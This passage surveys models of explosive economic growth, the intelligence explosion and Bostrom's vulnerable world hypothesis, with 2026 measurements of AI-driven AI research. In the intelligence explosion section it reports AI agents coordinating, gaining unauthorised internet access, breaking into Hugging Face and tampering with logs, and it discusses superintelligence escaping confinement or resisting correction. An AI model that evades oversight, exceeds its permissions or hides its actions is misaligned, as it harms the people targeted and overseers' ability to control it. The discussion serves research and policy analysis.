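In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Robin Hanson (1998) looks for past accelerations in economic growth by dividing history into hunting, farming and industrial modes. He estimates that each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before it. He takes this as a weak sign that a new mode might appear within a century, with output doubling in days.

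In Hanson's preferred fit, the economy's doubling time fell by a factor of about 250 with farming and about 140 with industry. Another jump of similar size would cut it to between 9 and 16 days, but this extrapolates from only two jumps. The economist David Roodman raises a deeper objection, that Hanson's equation treats the seeds of farming and industry as already present and growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. The equation fits the timing of the revolutions but does not explain what caused them.

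Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single accelerating process to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He used mathematics from finance that allows for random shocks, so a plague or a lucky invention can change the path of output from then on. In his preferred fit, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power 0.55, so it should rise by almost half when the economy doubles.

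Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible without making it inevitable, but in the fitted model it is almost certain. Starting from the 2019 level, output reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The chance that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. His plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), explains that these figures cover the randomness of history and the uncertainty in the fitted numbers, but not the chance that the model has the wrong form, which is the model uncertainty that Ord and his colleagues warned about. The 1 in 10⁶⁹ figure is therefore not an estimate of the odds in the real world.

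Roodman also tested how well the model would have predicted each period from the data before it. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulated histories, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. Since 1990 growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. The curve Roodman fitted to the whole record implies growth of about 9 percent a year by 2026, while the world economy has been growing by about 3 percent. If he refitted the model to the newer figures, the date at which it predicts infinite output would probably move later.

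Roodman did not take the date literally. In an earlier draft, he found that the infinities disappear if the model includes natural resources that growth can use up. An explosion can then turn into an implosion. He concluded that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that this instability could lead to either explosion or implosion.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of explosive growth in recent statistics. He argued that if computers were becoming good substitutes for labour and other inputs, productivity growth should accelerate and more income should go to the owners of capital, among other changes. Only two of his seven tests suggested that a singularity was approaching, and even those trends would take about a century to reach the levels his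 theory requires.

Nordhaus's tests rely on measured data and can be repeated. But they can detect only a change that builds up gradually, so they would give little warning of an abrupt jump like the ones in Hanson's model. His data also end before the current generation of AI.

### Guesswork before 1820

Most of the evidence for a long acceleration comes from centuries when nobody measured output. Roodman's series starts with output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, a guess of 4 million people multiplied by $400, the estimated amount a person needs to subsist. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled the most widely used population figures, conceded that they had occasionally just pulled numbers out of the sky. Kremer reprints two population estimates for 4000 BCE, 7 million and 86.5 million.

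Estimates of ancient income are weaker still. DeLong (1998) had figures for output per person only from 1820 onward. Hanson (2000) explains that DeLong inferred earlier income from population growth, using a relation between the two that held from about 1850 to 1950. Hanson then fitted his growth modes to the resulting estimates. Much of the ancient output curve is therefore derived from the population curve, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

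Kremer replied that random errors in the early figures would make a link between population and growth harder to find. He is right about random errors, but errors that follow a pattern may not have this effect, and historians are likely to make some when they fill gaps between a few scattered censuses.

The similar dates in this literature also do little to support one another. Heylighen's curve reaches infinity around 2040, Roodman's in 2047, and Johansen and Sornette's in 2052. A hyperbolic curve that passes through the present at a growth rate of 2 to 4 percent must reach infinity within a few decades, or perhaps a century. A curve fitted at any time in the industrial era would likewise put the singularity in the near future.

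Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the record fits a few separate growth spurts at least as well as one smooth acceleration. On this view, farming and industry each had their own causes, and growth need not have sped up between such events. We should expect another acceleration if a single process has been accelerating for 12,000 years. After two or three unusual events, another is possible, but past growth gives no reason to expect it soon. Growth in the nineteenth century jumped more than a smooth process would allow, which is a problem for Roodman and favours Garfinkel's reading.

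Economists have also questioned whether technology grows exponentially even in normal times. They measure it as total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and capital produces. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that it rises by roughly the same amount each year, rather than by the same percentage. Productivity that starts at 50 and gains 1 a year grows by 2 percent at first, but by only 1 percent once it reaches 100. The yearly gain itself stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. A follow-up paper, *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026), found the same pattern across countries and periods, and showed that professional forecasts fit it too.

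If they are right, percentage growth will by default fall slowly, the opposite of Roodman's curve. Their model does not explain what caused the three steps, so it cannot rule out a fourth.

### What newer models say about AI

Two recent models that include AI reach very different results. GATE, which the research group Epoch AI published in 2025, links spending on computing power to the share of tasks that machines can do. It can produce explosive growth within decades, mainly because machines in the model can eventually do every task.

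In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti built a model that gives weak links a larger part and is based on how automation has affected the American economy so far. Growth accelerates in the model, but very slowly. Output is only a few percent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and about a fifth higher in 2060. In their account, machines improve quickly and people hardly at all, so the tasks left to people hold output back for decades.

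Both results come from models rather than measurements of AI's effects. Jones and Tonetti's model has more empirical support because it reproduces past automation. But past machines never did most of the thinking in research, so the past may be a poor guide to the effects of machines that can. Economists could learn which model is more accurate by measuring how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks and whether output rises correspondingly.

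### How much risk of extinction is faster growth worth?

Most growth models leave out the possibility that the technology driving growth could also kill everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones modeled growth and this risk together. In the simplest version, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction each year. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep the gains, and Jones asked how long it should continue.

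The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and if it is 3, a quarter as much. Jones assumed that people today value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. As they get richer, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters relatively more. They should stop accepting the risk in exchange for growth when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the yearly risk.

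| Curvature γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

A person with γ equal to 1 would accept a one in three chance that everyone dies in exchange for great wealth, while someone with γ equal to 2 would stop before consumption had doubled. Economists have used values across this range, so the recommendation depends heavily on which value they choose.

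The contrast is sharper in a true singularity, where AI would offer infinite consumption at once. With γ at 1, well-being has no upper limit, and any risk short of certain death is acceptable under the formula. With γ at 2 or 3, well-being has a ceiling, and people who already live fairly well are not far below it, so they should accept a risk of at most about 14 percent or 8 percent, respectively. The result for γ at 1 seems to justify doubting unbounded utility more than taking the risk.

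Jones found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also cures diseases and extends life. They would then be risking lives to save lives, so the falling value of extra consumption would no longer matter much. However, the simple model includes only a choice between using AI and stopping, and leaves out waiting or paying to make AI safer.

Jones took up the second option in a 2025 paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* American agencies commonly value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's yearly output per person. Jones also noted that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. These comparisons make large spending on safety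 look reasonable, provided that the risk is real and that money would reduce it, neither of which economics can establish.

In *Advances in AI Will Boost Productivity, Living Standards over Time* (June 2025), Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas chart American output per person since 1870 and several possible paths to 2050. One path continues the old trend, and another runs slightly above it because AI helps productivity for a while. In a third, the "benign singularity", output shoots upwards as machines end scarcity. In a fourth, output falls to zero because humanity is extinct.

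Wynne and Derr wrote that little empirical evidence supported giving either extreme much weight, and they gave no probabilities. Their caution is a fair reading of the statistics, in which 150 years of American growth look almost like a straight line. But growth data cannot measure the risk of extinction, because they come only from economies that survived.

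## The intelligence explosion: machines that improve machines

In an intelligence explosion, machines do the research that improves machines. This feedback loop needs only computers and programs that are good at improving programs, so it is narrower than the economists' loop between output and research. For decades people could argue about an intelligence explosion only in the abstract. In 2026 AI companies published measurements of how much of their own research AI does, and outsiders began to check those measurements.

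### From Good to Chalmers

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one than people could, and its successor could do the same. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that people would never need to invent anything else. He thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

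Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong, because it needs a further premise about the size of each improvement. His premises allow each machine to improve on its predecessor by only half the previous percentage, such as 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5. The process could go on forever, yet no machine would ever be more than about 21 percent better than the first.

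Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, expected faster minds to leave people as far behind as people have left animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works. People solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can imagine what would happen if they tried something, and the new minds would run such simulations at much higher speeds. Vinge named four ways these minds might arise: AI programs, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

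Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and four years remain until 2030. AI systems now beat experts at some tasks, but *Our latest work* reports that none of six models Epoch AI tried on its own office work in November 2026 met the standard it sets for employees. Vinge also wrote that it would count against his forecast if hardware stopped improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate its design. Single processors stopped getting much faster around 2005, but manufacturers used more of them in parallel, and total computing power kept growing.

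The philosopher David Chalmers made the argument more precise in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He divided it into three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as a human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers attached the condition "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to make better ones, such as a war or a decision not to continue. Vinge, by contrast, thought competition would make the singularity unavoidable if it was possible.

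Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too, perhaps within centuries. The second premise holds if people build AI by a method they can extend, for example by adding computing power. Copying a brain neuron by neuron might not be such a method, because people could succeed without learning how to make a better brain. The third premise relies on his proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis rules out the dwindling series above, and it is the step critics attack most.

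### Benefit and danger from the same ability

Good's paper opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the benefits more concretely. They expect that an explosion could bring medical cures years or decades sooner, and perhaps also the atom-by-atom manufacturing that Drexler imagined. The paper, published in September, has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

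An intelligence explosion could end in catastrophe if the machine fails a condition that Good mentioned almost in passing, that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His argument does not show that the machine would meet this condition. A machine's skill at reaching goals does not determine which goals it has, so a machine more capable than its makers may not share their aims. If it doesn't, it could use the same ability that might have cured diseases to resist correction. Vinge thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and he listed human extinction among the possible results.

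He also doubted that anyone could confine it. He asked readers to imagine being held at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, the readers would surely find a way out. Chalmers proposed developing AI inside a simulated world first, but conceded that the simulation could not be perfectly sealed, because people can learn from it only if information leaks out.

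Chan and colleagues worry more about speed. Some dangers can accelerate more than the defences against them. AI might help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and inject each dose of vaccine. An explosion could also turn a state's modest military lead into a decisive one. And as people do less of the research, they lose the chance and the skill to notice mistakes, so a system with bad aims could pass them on to its successors.

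They illustrate the problem of control with an incident from July 2026. OpenAI had set about 1,200 AI agents to work separately on tests of hacking ability. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. This is good evidence that present systems can act together outside the limits set for them, but much weaker evidence for the worst case, because the agents did not build or corrupt a successor, and people found out and stopped them.

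### When each improvement speeds up the next

Chalmers' third premise becomes testable once it is an equation. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour. A common model is

dA/dt = c × E^λ × A^(1−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers help. If it is 1, twice as many make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. This is the economists' idea production function with 1 − β in place of φ.

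When AI does all the research, *E* depends on *A*. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to

A^(λ−β)

It rises as the software improves only if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles once. The table sets β to 1 and uses the time taken by the first doubling as its unit of time.

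| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 30 | never |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | never |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

At a value of 0.7, software keeps improving forever, but at a slowing rate. At 1.2, infinitely many doublings take only 7.7 times as long as the first one, so the equation has a finite-time singularity. Fully automating research is therefore not enough for an explosion, contrary to what Good supposed.

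### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence in 2025 and thought *r* was probably above 1 for AI software, though not by much. In a companion analysis, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a middle value of 1.2, chosen partly by judgment. The same year, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from historical data on three areas of AI research. Their central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but their 90 percent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last excludes a slowdown.

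Chan and colleagues projected progress using the averages of the central values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months, a recent estimate for improvements in training software. Each later doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. After some 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth at the present pace would take five weeks. Software would by then have improved more than 300-fold, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible. The formula also reaches infinity about two months later, so the tenfold result is close to the point where the model must fail.

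The average λ of 1.40 looks too high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but economists usually expect λ to be at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, while *r* is only their ratio. If λ were 0.7 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

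Several other errors could bias estimates of *r* in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Computing power grew rapidly during the period they studied, so some gains they credit to better software may be due to more computing, which would make the true *r* lower than estimated. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make the true *r* higher. And they measure how much computing power it takes to train a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how much it takes to run one.

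### Thorstad's objections and the replies

The singularity hypothesis holds that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that it rests on implausible assumptions about growth. It would require fast growth for a long time, and he thinks such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence.

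One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But this example also supports the other side, because an 18-fold increase over about four decades means that research effort doubled about every ten years, while chip density doubled every two. By that measure *r* was about 5, so diminishing returns would have been far too weak to prevent an explosion if the chips had been doing the research. This measure overstates *r* for labour alone, however, because Bloom's group also counted spending on equipment.

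Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. Computing power has grown exponentially, while performance in chess, Go and weather forecasting has improved roughly linearly. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that whether this is slow depends on the scale. Elo ratings in chess are logarithmic, so when a program's rating rises at a steady rate, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Nobody has found a natural scale for intelligence as a whole, which weakens both Thorstad's claim and any confident claim that intelligence will explode. For the feedback loop, the relevant measure is how fast a system improves its successor.

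Chalmers supported proportionality by pointing to the great difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that a comparison within the human range cannot establish what happens far outside it. This seems right, and the estimates of *r* have the same weakness, since they are based on decades when human researchers made the improvements.

His remaining objections concern bottlenecks and physical limits. Labour would not be scarce after full automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) a day. In one set of tests, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person a working day. At that rate, the computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, compared with the few thousand employed by the leading companies. The true number could be ten times higher or lower,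 and the estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

Those researchers would still need computers for their experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to ask whether labour can replace computing. It can in one version of their analysis, so an explosion remains possible. The other version assumes that experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and there a shortage of computing blocks the explosion. More efficient software does not help in that case, because it reduces the computing needed for an experiment of a given size but also increases the size of the frontier models that experiments have to match. The outcome therefore depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in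 large models. They already extrapolate some results from very small scales, but other results hold only at large scales.

AI could also help supply more hardware. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, chip design, and chip production. The two hardware loops could relieve a shortage of computing power, but building factories takes years, so Chan and colleagues treat software as the more immediate concern.

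Data might also run short, because the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly to sustain the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts, because a computer can quickly check whether an answer is correct. Much AI research offers similarly fast feedback, but biology often requires slow experiments with living cells. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce superb AI programmers while medicine advanced much less.

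Everyone accepts that physical limits will eventually push *r* below 1. Thorstad makes a strong case against a rise of many orders of magnitude, for which nobody has direct evidence. The case is weaker against the possibility that a few years of progress could be compressed into one, which requires only a limited period with *r* above 1.

### Why very fast is not infinite

The equation behind *r* treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. Ord calls the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes the "generation time". If this time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so no singularity is possible, however large the steps are. For the same reason, the population equation of 1960 no longer reaches infinity when calculated in yearly steps.

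Growth can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined programs taking over the job of making computers faster. If they double the speed of computers in two years, they then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink indefinitely. An AI system can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and a successor to the best chip-making machines might take decades.

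He finds a trajectory with several phases more plausible. Progress first grows at the pace of human research, then accelerates as machines take over the research and each cycle gets shorter. Once cycles cannot get any shorter, growth settles at a much faster exponential rate and finally levels off at some ceiling. The middle phases could still overwhelm any government. If each cycle took six weeks and doubled some ability, that ability would grow about 400-fold in a year.

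People disagree about an "intelligence explosion" partly because they use the term differently. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) surveys the terminology since Good and finds that most terms were never used again after they were coined. "Intelligence explosion" is still used, but with several meanings. Chan and colleagues use it to mean years of progress compressed into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for ability that becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord's argument implies that infinite ability at a finite date is very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out years of progress in months.

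Even if a measurement of an AI system becomes infinite, the result could be harmless. For example, the system's average time between mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making them, which may only mean that it has mastered a fairly narrow set of tasks.

### What companies and outsiders measured in 2026

Anthropic has published an index of how much of its research its Claude models do. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1 percent in March. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante* (Vlădescu, 2026), a Romanian news report that draws on the Wall Street Journal, describes the method. One Claude agent searched internal messages and documents and identified about 15,000 research activities.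 Another investigated how people and AI had done them, and a third rated the AI's part on a six-level scale. "Led" means that AI did most of the work under a person's supervision. None of the activities reached the top level, full autonomy.

The rise is steep enough that moderate errors in the ratings would hardly obscure it. But Claude rated itself, the company chose the scale, and a count of activities is a poor measure of how much each one contributed to progress.

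OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has predicted an autonomous AI research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028 (Lermen, 2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. But people still have to step in. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's model GPT-6 fails some of the company's own tests of finding faults in research work, which experienced researchers can pass in hours or days.

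None of this shows whether AI itself is improving faster. In the spring, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Staff reported at the time that AI made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research disputed the estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guessed that the pace of progress would double if researchers really worked about five times as fast.

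METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic with access to confidential research, staff interviews and data on unreleased models. It published its assessment on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. The Indian Express gives the statistical range as 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it attributed perhaps 80 percent of it to AI, with considerable uncertainty. It found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year.

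This is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop has begun to matter, because outsiders gathered it and it concerns the pace of progress. The size of the acceleration is less certain because it depends on where the analyst divides "before" from "after", as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out for Anthropic's earlier figures. Splitting the trend at one model gave a speed-up of 1.86 times, and splitting it at the next gave 4.28. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a similar near-doubling in the pace of progress across the industry in April 2024, roughly when models trained to reason step by step were on the rise. A new method can speed up progress for a while without any feedback loop, so METR has to separate the two effects when it estimates AI's share.

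Anthropic's staff told METR that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. If both figures are right, productivity rose twelvefold while the pace of work less than doubled, which suggests that something other than staff time limits much of the work. But people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had actually made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the programmers' error is still a reason to distrust such reports.

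*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes two interpretations of these changes. To some observers, they look like the start of Good's loop. Others compare AI with spreadsheets or modern programming languages, which also made people faster but left them in charge. METR's findings offer some support for both views, since people still controlled the research and the models could not yet make highly significant contributions alone at the most important stages of training.

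### Does the loop sustain itself?

Tom Cunningham and eight other economists call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up progress without growth in human labour, computing or other outside inputs. Their test resembles *r* > 1 but also works while people still do part of the research. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms changes the rate of further discovery directly, because the remaining ideas may be easier or harder to find, and indirectly, because better algorithms make more capable AI, which helps with the research. Acceleration sustains itself if the two effects together raise the rate of discovery by more than 1 percent. If the direct effect were 0.5 percent and the indirect effect 0.3 percent, growth would gradually slow.

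They then made a rough calculation using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. They estimate that the feedback is strong enough only if each additional point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Since the launch of AI programs that write code on their own, the gain has been about 9 percent a point. Over ten points, gains of 9 percent multiply productivity by 2.4, and gains of 15 percent multiply it by about 4. The feedback was therefore too weak in September 2026, though it appeared to be getting stronger.

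The result is fragile because the 9 percent comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. In a METR note (2026), two of the economists call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They also considered whether shortages of data or computing would end an acceleration early. They found the evidence for each less than overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

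METR's November finding does not settle this either. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year, so its progress still had a large outside input. Training compute could remain essential without growing faster than before. To show that the loop sustains itself, a company would have to keep accelerating its progress with constant computing power and staff, and no company has tried this.

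Forecasts from inside the industry go beyond this evidence. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) put the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote the September paper with 21 others. Vlădescu reports that Clark has since named 2027 as the more likely year. Clark's opinion is informative because he sees unpublished data, but he also helps to run a company whose value depends partly on such expectations. Anthropic itself wrote in *When AI builds itself* that fully autonomous self-improvement is "not inevitable".

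Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before it is clear whether an intelligence explosion will happen, because one could move faster than ordinary lawmaking. They suggest that companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour. They also suggest conditions or limits on scaling up automated research, ways to verify that rivals comply, and emergency plans in case control fails. But a government might use a limit to hold back every company except its favourite, and a delay would postpone cures. Reporting has far smaller drawbacks and would be useful even without an explosion. It would also give economists data that they now have to guess when they estimate whether *r* is above 1.

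## Bostrom's urn of inventions and the absence of visible civilizations

The physicists, biologists and AI researchers in the earlier cases each worried about a particular technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks whether invention is dangerous in general. He compares it to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, since people cannot un-invent anything. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

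### Bombs made of glass and metal

A nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world with different physics, where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

A government that learned of this could close the physics departments, but dismissed physicists would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would discover the method independently. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but broken glass would litter the landscape for years. Meanwhile, extortionists, fanatics and people who only wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the survivors abandon the cities, give up electricity and live under constant police surveillance. In the pessimistic version, order collapses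 until nobody can build a bomb. If civilization later recovered, somebody would use the method again.

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

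Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than twice that of both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined, but far short of extinction. The low threshold makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy. It also makes history more useful as evidence, because survivors would record such a disaster, while extinction would leave no observers. No invention has yet devastated the civilization that made it, but later inventions are more powerful than earlier ones, so this record is weak evidence about the next invention.

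Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made of glass and metal |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that the attacker expects to survive |
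| 2b | Very many people gain from actions that each do slight damage | Greenhouse gases that warm the earth by 15 or 20°C |
| 0 | People proceed with ordinary care, but the technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that turns the earth into strange matter |

Whether a technology creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm one use does. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to build a weapon. Most cities would probably escape if the weapon were a small nuclear bomb, but one such group would be enough to devastate civilization if it were a pathogen that kills billions. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, belongs to the part of the apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter.

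A Type 2a vulnerability can arise from ordinary motives. In the Cold War, both superpowers kept missiles on submarines that the other could not reliably find, so neither could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had a reason to attack before the other did.

### Surveillance and lasting tyranny

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much more effective policing, and global governance.

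Bostrom rejects a general halt to invention as unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls "differential technological development". For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because a slight fall in the price of nuclear power would not make up for easier access to bombs.

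Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk from Type 1 vulnerabilities. Nobody knows how many people willing to cause destruction a future technology would require. If that number is equally likely to fall in any of several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), halving the apocalyptic residual covers only about a third of one order. Bostrom therefore estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk by 5 or 10 percent.

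That leaves policing and global governance. In what Bostrom calls the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI programs analyse the recordings immediately and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who can send police or a drone. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. It would not stop a government from starting a war, so the world would also need an institution able to make states disarm and to inspect them. He thinks this institution and the surveillance system together would be enough to protect against most vulnerabilities.

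They would also have to exist in advance. A surveillance system takes years to build, but a blogger might explain how anyone could kill millions with a laboratory's result only days after it is published. Bostrom therefore discusses building a system and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch the system on. Requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use the data would be a partial safeguard.

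The main objection to these remedies is that they could lead to tyranny. *AI acceleration* describes what Toby Ord calls a "world in chains", in which a global regime uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. Past tyrannies have often fallen to foreign armies, rebels or rivals, but a world government would have no foreign enemies, and total surveillance would leave no room for rebels. The low threshold for devastation makes this objection more serious, because humanity might well recover from losing 15 percent of its people but might never recover from a worldwide police state that grew out of the Panopticon.

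*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* reads Bostrom as arguing for a more powerful state, but his stated conclusion is only that the hypothesis is one more reason for such powers. He leaves open whether it outweighs the reasons against them. He also suggests starting with narrower measures, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. These would threaten liberty much less, but would protect only against dangers that somebody has already thought of.

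### The arithmetic of repeated risk

If people keep drawing from the urn, even a moderate risk becomes fatal in time. Ord has put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. If the risk stayed at that level, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16 percent. If it halved every century instead, the chance of surviving forever would be

5/6 × 11/12 × 23/24 × 47/48 × … ≈ 70 percent

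The table adds a case between these two, in which the risk falls more and more slowly.

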